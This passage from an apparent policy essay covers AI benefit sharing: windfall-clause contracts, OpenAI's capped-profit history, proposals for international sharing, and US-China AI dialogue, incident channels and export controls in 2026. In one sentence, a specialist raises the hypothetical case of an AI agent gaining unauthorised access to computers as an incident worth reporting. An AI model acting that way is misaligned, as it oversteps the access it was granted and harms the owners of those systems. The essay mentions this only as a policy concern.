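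Companies have a reason to sign the proposed contract early, while they don't know which of them will make a windfall. An early signer gives up money it will probably never make, and gets a better reputation and perhaps less hostile regulators in return. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors could sign such a contract without breaching their duties to shareholders. The contract would hold only if the company still had to obey the courts and the government didn't take the windfall for itself. It would bind companies but not states, so a rival government would have to trust the other country to let its companies pay.

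No leading AI company is known to have signed the clause, but OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it dropped the caps and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. The non-profit may well have gained from owning valuable shares immediately, but investors had renegotiated a promise about extreme profits as soon as such profits began to look possible.

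Research on sharing between countries still mostly lists options. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to AI systems, and the money they earn. A country that receives chips and training can keep using them after a dispute with its supplier, but the supplier can cut off access to a model within hours. Exporters worry about sharing the technology because they can't take it back. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Such a fund would help its recipients now but give them no claim on what AI earns later.

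### The United States and China in 2026

The two countries held their first official dialogue under the new arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced that the dialogue would continue. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says that the dialogue is for exchanging views on the "risks and benefits related to AI", and that the countries will set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence".

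Neither text commits anyone to share gains. The same summit produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, so both governments can agree on specific amounts when they want to exchange something, but on AI they agreed only to talk. According to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*, Trump said the next day that China wanted to stop American progress and that he did not want to "integrate" AI work with China, because the United States was so far ahead.

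The incident channel may still be useful. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, suggested to VOA that it could carry a warning when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Practising such exchanges might make it easier for states to verify any larger bargain they later made.

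Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

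Gorbachev judged Reagan's offer by what the United States was willing to sell at the time. Chinese leaders who did the same in November 2026 would have found little encouragement. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries opposed the measure, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the older AI chips it had licences to sell to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Bessent attributed this partly to weak Chinese demand, since China is trying to develop its own chips. Three days later Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out one of the few stakes that a foreign country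 could physically hold.
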